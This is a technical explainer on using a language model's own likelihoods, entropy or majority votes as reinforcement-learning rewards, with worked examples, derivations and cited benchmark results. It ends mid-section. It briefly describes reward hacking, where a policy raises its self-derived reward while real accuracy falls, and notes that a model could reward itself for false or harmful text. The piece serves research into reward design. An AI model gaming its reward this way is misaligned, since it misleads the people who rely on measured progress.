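# Can a policy's own likelihoods serve as a trustworthy reward signal?

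## What does it mean to reward a policy with its own likelihoods?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward usually comes from outside the model, from people who compare responses, a separate reward model that imitates those comparisons, or a program that checks a final answer against a known one. Such supervision is expensive, and some tasks have no known answer to check against.

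Several research groups have tried taking the reward from the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, so an algorithm can reward responses for being probable, without any labels. This looks circular, and whether it can work depends on how closely the model's probabilities follow the quality of its responses, both at the start and after training has changed those probabilities.

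### The probability of a response

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The chain rule of probability turns these into a probability for a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the last of which marks the end:

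$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. In this example it is about −21.

We use an invented example throughout, in which someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model can give only five responses. The last column shows each response's log-likelihood divided by its number of tokens, counting each word, the full stop and the end marker as one token each.

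| Response | Right? | Probability | Log-likelihood | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | no | 0.35 | −1.05 | −0.35 |
| "Canberra." | yes | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.40 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | yes | 0.15 | −1.90 | −0.32 |
| "It is Canberra." | yes | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.46 |
| "I don't know." | no | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.46 |

The three wordings of "Canberra" have a combined probability of 0.55, so the most likely answer is right even though the most likely single string is wrong. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point to the same difficulty in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Because a model divides its probability among paraphrases, the probability of any one wording understates the total probability the model assigns to the answer.

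### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the standard objective, which trades the average reward $r$ against the distance the policy moves from a reference model, usually its own starting point:

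$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. With the original model as the reference, a policy that always answers "Sydney." has a divergence of 1.05, and one that always answers "Canberra." has a divergence of 1.20. The penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference, but it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

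The reward then has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues, who use GRPO, sample seven responses per problem. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the result. A scorer that rates wrong responses only slightly above correct ones can therefore do as much harm as one that rates them far above.

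### The rewards in use

In the table below, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The symbol $\hat a$ denotes the most common final answer among the model's samples, $a^{*}$ is a supplied reference answer, and $z$ is the reasoning the model writes before answering.

| Reward | Formula | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
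| Summed log-likelihood | $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | None |
| Length-averaged log-likelihood | $\frac{1}{T}\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | None |
| Raw probability | $\pi(y\mid x)$ | None |
| Negative token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | None |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\parallel p_t)$ | None |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer of $y$ is $\hat a$, else 0 | None, apart from a rule for extracting answers |
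| Log-ratio to a reference model | $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ | A second model, and usually the preference data that separated the two |
| Likelihood of a reference answer | $\log\pi(a^{*}\mid x,z)$ | A written answer for every prompt |
| Probability of "True" | $\pi(\text{True}\mid x,y,\text{"is this right?"})$ | None, unless the prompt includes labelled examples |

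A reward is intrinsic if it comes only from the model's own probabilities or samples. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides intrinsic rewards into those that measure certainty within one response and those that measure agreement across several.

The summed log-likelihood is the simplest choice, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) build their theory on it in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Since no token can add a positive amount, the sum tends to favour short responses. Averaging over length changes the order and moves "The capital is Canberra." to the top in the example. This improvement comes only from the sentence's length, because "The capital is Sydney." would have gained just as much if it had the same probability. The names used in this literature don't reliably indicate whether the sum is divided by length. Zhang, Zhang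 and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, call the average "trajectory-level entropy" and note that they added the division by length themselves, while Yang and colleagues give the undivided sum for the same method.

*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) rewards the raw probability. It describes majority voting as selecting the mode (the single most probable output) and aims to do the same directly. Its objective is the probability that two independent samples are identical, $\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)^2$. In the Canberra example, two samples are the same string with probability 0.255 but give the same answer with probability 0.435. "Sydney." has the highest raw probability, while Canberra wins the vote if enough samples are taken. Raw probability can replace voting only where each answer has essentially one wording, which is rarely true of responses that include reasoning.

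Token entropy and self-certainty depend on the whole next-token distribution, regardless of how probable the chosen token was. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) writes four certainty rewards as one formula, $f\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t g(p_t,y_t)\big)$, with different choices of $f$ and $g$, and divides them mainly by whether they depend on the chosen token's probability. All five responses about Australia begin from the same distribution over first tokens, so token entropy and self-certainty give them identical credit at that step. The choice between "Sydney" and "Canberra" can affect the score only through the tokens that follow and the number of tokens in the average.

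The two rewards can also rank the same distributions differently. Negative entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\parallel U)$ minus a constant, while self-certainty is $\mathrm{KL}(U\parallel p_t)$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, compare the distributions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001). The first has much lower entropy, 0.17 against 0.70, because nearly all its probability is on one token, but the second has higher self-certainty, 3.57 against 2.08. Self-certainty gives every token equal weight, so it rises when a model assigns less probability to unlikely tokens, even if two candidates remain tied at the top.

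To compute the majority-vote reward, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to a question, extracts their final answers, and gives a reward of 1 to each response with the most common answer. All three wordings of "Canberra" then earn the same reward of 1 if Canberra wins the vote. With only three samples, Sydney would win an outright majority 28% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling noise from cases where the model's most common answer is itself wrong. For questions with two possible answers, the paper proves that the noise falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. Drawing more samples doesn't remove the second kind of error, and in general one can't detect it without outside labels.

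The log-ratio compares the likelihoods that a policy and a reference model assign to the same response. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses by raising the log-ratio of the better one relative to that of the worse one. While the policy still equals its reference, every log-ratio is zero and the reward cannot distinguish between responses, so any information in the reward must come from the training that moved the policy away from the reference. That training normally uses human preferences. Wang and colleagues instead build the pairs from majority votes and use the previous step's policy as the reference, so no outside information enters the training.

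When a reference answer is available, the reward can be the likelihood the policy assigns to that answer instead of to its own. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let the model write its reasoning and then compute how probable the reference answer is given that reasoning. They compare the log-probability with several alternatives, including the raw probability, which is the chance that the model would reproduce the reference answer exactly. Because the policy doesn't choose the answer being scored, it cannot earn a high reward by becoming confident in a wrong one. Evidence that this reward works is therefore weak evidence that intrinsic rewards do.

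To get the probability of "True", Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability of (A). This method is appealing because the model may give a low probability of "True" to a wrong answer that it is likely to write.

### Frozen and live scorers

Every reward in the table depends on a model's probabilities or samples, and the experimenter has to choose whether they come from a fixed copy of the model (a frozen scorer) or from the policy as it changes (a live scorer). Huang and colleagues use the base model as a frozen scorer, and *ETS* (2026), a paper on steering a model's outputs without retraining it, computes average log-probability and entropy under a fixed reference model. Zhao and colleagues use live self-certainty and run a frozen version for comparison. The votes of Zuo and colleagues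 are also live, since each comes from the current policy's samples. Li and colleagues refer to a "frozen copy" of the model, but their scorer is live by this definition, because their pseudo-code takes the probability from the current model and only stops the gradient from passing through it.

Whether the scorer is live or frozen determines which changes to a policy can raise its reward. If one policy always writes "Sydney." and another always writes "Canberra.", a live scorer gives each policy's response a probability of 1 and so a log-likelihood of 0, the highest possible value. Both policies therefore get the same reward. A frozen copy of the original model gives "Sydney." −1.05 and "Canberra." −1.20, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. A live score can also rise without any change in the text, because the policy has become more concentrated, whereas a frozen score rises only when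 the policy writes different responses or writes the same ones in different proportions.

### Two tests of trust

A likelihood can fail as a reward because it ranks existing outputs wrongly, which the ranking test checks for on a fixed set of outputs. It can also rank outputs well at first but badly once a policy trains on it, which the optimisation test checks for during training.

The ranking test compares each right response to a prompt with each wrong one. Within-prompt ranking accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the right response scores higher, with ties counting half, averaged over prompts that have both kinds of response. Random guessing gets 50%. In the Canberra example, which has six pairs, log-likelihood gets 42%, the length-averaged version gets 58%, and a majority vote gets 100% if the winning answer is correct. These figures count each distinct response once. If the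 responses are instead sampled from the model, log-likelihood falls to 20%, because "Sydney." then makes up most of the wrong responses.

A related measure pools responses to many prompts. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, again with ties counting half. As Kadavath and colleagues note, it measures how well a score discriminates, not calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Pooling can make a reward look much better than it is. Suppose an easy question has nine right responses scoring −2 and one wrong response scoring −1, and a hard question has one right response scoring −10 and nine wrong ones scoring −9. The AUROC is 0.81 because the scores separate the easy question from the hard one. But within-prompt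 accuracy is zero, and GRPO would push the policy towards the wrong response on both questions. Within-prompt accuracy is therefore the relevant measure for judging a training reward.

Huang and colleagues use a more demanding form of the ranking test, called best-of-N, in which they draw N responses, keep the one with the highest score, and measure how often it is right. Selection magnifies a mistake at the top of the ranking. A random response about Australia is right 55% of the time, but the likeliest of ten is right only about 1% of the time, because the ten almost always include "Sydney."

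The optimisation test needs a measure of quality that is not used in training. He et al. track the majority-vote reward, how often it agrees with the reward computed from the true answer, and accuracy on separate competition problems. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, as eventually happened in their runs, the policy is reward hacking, which means it is raising the measured reward without improving what that reward was meant to measure.

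A reward can pass the ranking test and still fail this one, even when the outputs stay the same. Raw probability and summed log-likelihood always put responses in the same order, so they get identical ranking accuracy. Suppose three responses have log-likelihoods of −20, −30 and −40. After GRPO's normalisation, the sum gives them rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the middle response is pushed neither up nor down. Raw probability gives 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, because the second and third probabilities are negligible beside the first, and this pushes the middle response down as hard as the worst.

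## Why might a next-word predictor contain a reward function?

Reinforcement learning turns a reward into a policy. For the KL-regularised objective in the previous section, one can also work backwards from the best policy and its reference to the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Several papers apply the same reasoning to ordinary language models, which learned to predict text and never received a reward. They treat such a model as if reinforcement learning had produced it, and find that the corresponding reward is the model's own log-likelihood. The algebra is exact, so the argument depends mostly on assumptions about the people who wrote the training text.

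### Energies and the partition function

An energy-based model gives every possible output a number called its energy, $E(x,y)$, and makes low-energy outputs more probable:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-E(x,y))}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\exp(-E(x,y'))$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ is the partition function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, note that the energy alone determines the relative probabilities of outputs, while the partition function is usually intractable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum over twenty-token responses has about $10^{94}$ terms.

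Adding the same number to the energy of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because $Z(x)$ changes to compensate. In the Canberra example, adding 100 to all five energies would raise "Sydney." from 1.05 to 101.05 and "Canberra." from 1.20 to 101.20, but the model would be the same. A reward is an energy with its sign reversed, so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities either.

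### From a reward to a policy and back

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

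Substituting this into the objective for any candidate policy $\pi$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^{*}$, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

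Suppose a checker gives the right answers about Australia a reward of 1 and the other two responses 0, with $\beta=0.5$. The solution multiplies the probability of each right response by $e^{2}\approx7.39$ and then divides all the probabilities by $Z=4.51$, which raises the total probability of "Canberra" from 55% to 90%. The three wordings keep their original proportions because they earn the same reward. If we try to recover the rewards from these probabilities, the scaled log-ratio is 0.25 for the right responses and −0.75 for the others. Both values are lower than the actual rewards by $\beta\log Z=0.75$, but the difference between them is still 1, the same as the difference between the actual rewards.

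*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is built on this inversion. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the method assumes that people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and the log-ratios can stand in for the rewards:

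$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss fits a reward model to the preferences and trains the policy at the same time. The scaled log-ratio is the policy's implicit reward. It is a sum of per-token terms, and *TreeBoN* (2024) uses the partial sums to score unfinished responses.

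The inversion works for any policy, however it came about. If the reference is a uniform distribution over responses, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for entropy (a measure of how spread out the policy is), and the formula reduces to

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+c(x)$$

with $\alpha$ as the weight on entropy. Every policy is thus the best possible one for a reward equal to its own log-likelihood. This is true of a good model, and just as true of one trained on random strings of letters. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) follows a similar route to the length-averaged log-likelihood, which it uses as a reward in training small models.

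### Whole responses and single tokens

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that a language model can represent any given energy over complete responses, even though it chooses one token at a time. They also prove that the correspondence between such models and energies is one-to-one. For each candidate token, the model computes a logit, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability, before the rest of the response exists.

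Let the state $s$ be the prompt together with the tokens so far, and let $q(s,a)$ be the logit of token $a$. Define

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp q(s,a),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

On the energy side, a response's score is the sum of scores $r(s,a)$ for its tokens, and all of it may fall on the last one. The conversion from scores to logits is

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s\oplus a)$$

where $s\oplus a$ is the state after appending $a$. The $V$ term drops out when $a$ ends the response. Since each logit depends on the logits one step later, the calculation starts at the last token and works back.

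For example, a model might be prompted to name a large American city, with only four possible responses of two tokens each. The second token receives the whole score.

| Response | Score | exp(score) | Energy-based probability | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York" | 1.79 | 6 | 6/12 | 7/12 × 6/7 |
| "New Delhi" | 0 | 1 | 1/12 | 7/12 × 1/7 |
| "Los Angeles" | 1.39 | 4 | 4/12 | 5/12 × 4/5 |
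| "Los Alamos" | 0 | 1 | 1/12 | 5/12 × 1/5 |

After "New", the logits of "York" and "Delhi" are their scores, so "York" has probability 6/7 and $V=\log(6+1)=\log 7$. After "Los", $V=\log(4+1)=\log 5$. Neither first token has a score of its own, so their logits are these values of $V$, which already include the scores of everything that could follow. "New" therefore has probability 7/12 and "Los" has 5/12. Multiplying the probabilities along each row gives the energy-based probabilities exactly.

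In reinforcement learning, $V$ is called the soft value of a state, and the conversion is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the soft value of what comes next. The general equation averages over possible next states. Text needs no average, because appending a token to a state always leads to the same new state. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule of probability alone. Summing over a response, the intermediate values cancel:

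$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}r(s_t,y_t)-V(x)$$

The log-likelihood is the total score minus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The proof treats the logits as a table with a free entry for every context, which no real model has. For learned logits, Blondel and colleagues show that the divergence between the energy-based distribution and the model is at most $2T$ times the largest logit error in any context, where $T$ is the maximum length. At 1,000 tokens, a largest error of 0.01 gives a bound of 20, while the policy that always answers "Canberra" has a divergence of 1.20. A network also has to estimate the value of all possible continuations from the preceding text alone, and the theorem doesn't cover failures to learn this.

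Their experiments used small transformers with at most 65,536 possible sequences, which allowed exact calculation. Energy-based and autoregressive models reached the same minimum loss. However, when the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one sequence, the two models' distributions converged but their logits did not. A model can therefore fit its data almost perfectly and still have badly wrong scores for improbable responses. These errors matter when training searches for new high-reward outputs.

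### The endogenous reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version, the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$, the soft Q-function, is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state. An action's probability therefore grows exponentially with its $Q$ value, and a smaller $\alpha$ means the expert chooses the best actions more consistently.

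Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply this to text. One form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the $Q$ that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely under the softmax rule. If the actions are tokens, this is the objective of next-token prediction, so a trained model's logits already solve it. Subtracting the next state's soft value from each logit gives what the paper calls the endogenous reward:

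$$\hat r(s_t,y_t)=\alpha\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

Over a whole response this adds up to $\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$. GRPO's normalisation removes both $V(x)$ and $\alpha$, which leaves the summed log-likelihood.

*Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) presents an earlier version of this idea, which subtracts the largest logit at the next step instead of the soft value. The total reward compares each chosen token with the most likely one at that point, so a response that always takes the most likely token gets the maximum. Hao and colleagues froze the scorer and trained T5-Base, a small text model, on dialogue prompts without reference replies. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human replies, rose from 3.69 to 4.30, compared with 3.73 for training on the model's own outputs. This is weak evidence about correctness,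 because overlap with human text is close to what likelihood measures. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence to fine-tuning on demonstrations and reports gains in instruction-following from further training on the recovered reward.

### What the text cannot determine

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. In the city example, adding 3 to the logits of both "York" and "Delhi" changes no probability, but it lowers the recovered reward for "New" by 3 and raises the reward for the token after it by 3. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood doesn't change at all under such shifts. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data of the same kind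 doesn't help distinguish these rewards.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that one could determine the reward up to a constant by also observing agents that discount the future differently or act in an environment with different transitions. Text has only one set of transitions, because appending a token always has the same effect. Another option is to add a constraint during training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a term to next-token prediction that links the values of successive states. Ordinary pretraining has no such term.

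Complete responses are easier to deal with, because the transfers between tokens cancel when the token rewards are summed. Two responses to one prompt have a definite difference in reward once $\alpha$ is fixed. Rewards for different prompts still cannot be compared, and neither can the rewards of individual tokens. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the reward is undetermined wherever the expert never goes, even with this cancellation, and a policy in training may well go there.

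### The error bounds

Li, Xu and colleagues prove two results about the endogenous reward, both assuming that the training text came from a maximum-entropy expert for the true reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context. For two responses of $T$ tokens, the preference probability computed from the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most $\alpha T\varepsilon/2$. This bound holds because the prompt terms cancel, each response's log-likelihood is off by at most $T\varepsilon$, and the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4.

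The bound is loose for text of ordinary length. With $\alpha=1$ and 200 tokens, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 brings it to 1, which rules nothing out. Next-token training also reduces the average error on contexts in the data, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on any context.

The second result compares the original model with a policy trained to maximise that model's frozen endogenous reward. The original model's shortfall from the expert is at most of order $T^{2}\varepsilon$, because an early mistake leads into contexts the expert seldom visited, where further mistakes follow. The trained policy's shortfall is at most of order $T\varepsilon$. The paper presents this as the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models. But both figures are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't establish that the trained policy is better.

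If the original model is perfect ($\varepsilon=0$), it is identical to the expert, but the policy trained without a KL penalty always gives the single most likely response. (With a penalty, it would settle on the original probabilities raised to a power.) The theory assumes that the most likely response is the best one and that the expert's other responses are random lapses. Under that assumption, the trained policy is at least as good as the expert, and any improvement would come from removing the lapses. In the Canberra example, the trained policy always answers "Sydney."

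Li, Xu and colleagues add that a second round would achieve nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

### Benchmarks and training

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better than the other, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the scorer. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. Generative Verifier is the same model prompted to judge whether a response is good, and Skywork is a reward model trained on preferences. The average covers the benchmark's easy, normal and hard pairs.

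| Scorer | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Generative Verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward matches a trained reward model on average without any training of its own, but this is because of its results on chat. In maths and code it is only slightly better than guessing, and on the hard pairs it is no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been through preference training before its release, so its likelihoods reflect more than next-token prediction.

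In the training experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was both the policy and the frozen scorer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, to 10.7 on Minerva. In the only example shown in the paper, the original model drifts into writing Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Some of the improvement may come from tidier output rather than better reasoning. The paper doesn't include a comparison with an uninformative reward, which could help separate the two.

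The reward in these experiments also differs from the one in the theorems. The implementation multiplies each token's reward by a weight that shrinks along the response, by a factor of 0.95 per token in the mathematics training. There, responses can be up to 1,024 tokens long, but about 95% of the total weight falls on the first 60. Because the weights are unequal, the soft values no longer cancel, and the total reward depends on logit offsets that next-token training leaves undetermined. In the city example, adding 3 to the logits after "New" now lowers the reward of both "New" responses by 0.15, although it changes no probabilities. The results are evidence that a score derived from logits is useful, but only indirect evidence for the log-likelihood reward that the theory supports.

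### Whose reward is it?

All of this assumes that the training text was written by one expert pursuing one reward. Web text comes from people with different levels of knowledge, who may want to inform, sell, amuse or deceive. Suppose the model's probabilities for Australia's capital reflect how often people write each response. The recovered reward for "Sydney." then exceeds that for "Canberra." by $\alpha\log(0.35/0.30)$, or about $0.15\alpha$, because the mistake is common. The reward for "Canberra." exceeds that for "The capital is Canberra." by $0.69\alpha$, although both are correct, because the shorter wording is twice as frequent.

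The recovered reward therefore measures how likely the people who wrote the training text were to write a response in that context, on a logarithmic scale and relative to other responses to the same prompt. It measures quality only to the extent that those people wrote better responses more often. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects on these grounds that the endogenous reward tracks "statistical likelihood rather than deductive soundness". *LC-ERD* instead builds a consensus from sampled solutions that pass a check on the final result, and reports reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above standard endogenous rewards.

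The expert assumption is more plausible for a model fine-tuned on carefully chosen demonstrations, or for one whose prompt narrows down the kind of author. Li, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt using preference data from four domains. With instructions written for academic answers, the endogenous reward picked the preferred academic response 76.9% of the time. When the same model scored the same responses with instructions for entertainment, the figure fell to 30.4%, well below chance. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that implicit rewards, even when trained on preference data, tend to generalise worse than explicit reward models. Li, Xu and colleagues also warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful text that fits its learned patterns, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or rule-based checks.

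## Do generative models rank outputs as well as models trained to tell good from bad?

A reward model learns from labels that mark some responses as better than others, while a next-word predictor learns from text without such labels. Statisticians studied a simpler version of this contrast long before large language models, by comparing generative classifiers, which model how the data arise, with classifiers that model only the labels. Generative classifiers can work better when labels are scarce. That advantage doesn't carry over directly to likelihood rewards, because generative classifiers still learn from labels, and a language model's raw likelihood is learned without them.

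### Two kinds of classifier

A classifier sorts inputs, such as emails, into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Write $c$ for the class and $f=(f_1,\dots,f_n)$ for the features of an input, which might record whether each of $n$ words appears in an email. A discriminative classifier learns $p(c\mid f)$, the probability of each class given the features, or a rule that goes straight from features to a class. A generative classifier learns how common each class is, $p(c)$, and what inputs look like within each class, $p(f\mid c)$. It then gets the class probabilities from Bayes' rule:

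$$p(c\mid f)=\frac{p(f\mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(f\mid c')\,p(c')}$$

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared two simple classifiers: naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression, which is discriminative. Both classify an input by a weighted sum of its features and differ only in how they set the weights. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class and computes the weights from estimates of each $p(f_i\mid c)$, which it gets by counting. Logistic regression picks the weights that best predict the labels.

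With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it finds the best possible weights of this form and naive Bayes may not if its independence assumption fails. For example, if "bank" and "account" nearly always appear together in spam, naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence, while logistic regression can split one weight between them.

The independence assumption helps when data is scarce. Naive Bayes estimates about $2n$ separate probabilities. The chance that an estimate from $m$ examples is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\exp(-2\varepsilon^2m)$, so the chance that any of the $2n$ estimates is off by that much is at most $4n\exp(-2\varepsilon^2m)$. Keeping this chance small takes a number of examples proportional to $\log n$, whereas logistic regression needs a number proportional to $n$. Going from a thousand features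 to a million doubles the number of examples for naive Bayes and multiplies it by a thousand for logistic regression. The logarithmic result also requires that most features carry some information about the class, so that small errors in the estimates rarely change a decision.

Ng and Jordan therefore expected two regimes, with naive Bayes ahead on small training sets and logistic regression ahead on large ones. They tested this on 15 public datasets. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, report that logistic regression didn't finish ahead on six of the 15, mainly because those datasets were too small. When they replaced naive Bayes with a generative classifier that allows for correlated features, the two regimes disappeared in two of the eight datasets they tried. They think the choice between generative and discriminative classifiers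 depends on whether one has more confidence in a model of the inputs and labels together or in a model of the labels given the inputs. A generative classifier whose assumptions are correct can stay ahead even on large training sets.

The 2001 analysis also assumed that logistic regression minimises the number of classification errors directly, which is impractical. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) use the standard logistic loss instead, extend the proof to more than two classes, and get the same rates of $\log n$ and $n$. They also trained both classifiers on features from seven pre-trained vision models. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster every time, but that doesn't help much if the final error is high, and the two regimes appeared in only half of the experiments.

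In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One*, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) built the joint energy-based classifier, a hybrid that both classifies inputs and models their distribution. An ordinary neural classifier computes a score $s_c(f)$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Adding a constant to all of one input's scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the hybrid can also use the scores to model the inputs, by treating $-\log\sum_c\exp s_c(f)$ as the input's energy. Training raises $\log p(c\mid f)+\log p(f)$, and the second term requires sampling from the model, which makes training slow and often unstable. The class probabilities and the likelihood come from the same scores, but an input can have a low likelihood and still clearly belong to one class.

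### Text classifiers built from transformers

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained every model from scratch on nine text-classification datasets, using 1, 6 or 12 layers and anywhere from 128 examples to the full dataset. The discriminative model was an encoder, which reads a whole text and gives each label a probability. The generative model most like a chatbot was an autoregressive classifier, which learns to predict the words of a text given its label. It classifies a new text by picking the label with the highest $\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{label})$.

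With one layer, only the encoder kept improving as the training data grew, and the two regimes didn't appear. With 12 layers, the autoregressive classifier and a diffusion model, which learns to restore masked text step by step, beat the encoder on small training sets, but their lead shrank as the data grew. On large training sets, the best 12-layer model was a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Kasa and colleagues call it "pseudo-generative" because it doesn't give a true probability for the whole text.

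They also corrupted the test texts. The table shows what share of the tokens they had to drop, or replace with random tokens, before a 12-layer model's F1 score fell by 10%. (The F1 score combines how many of a class's members a model finds with how often it is right when it picks that class.)

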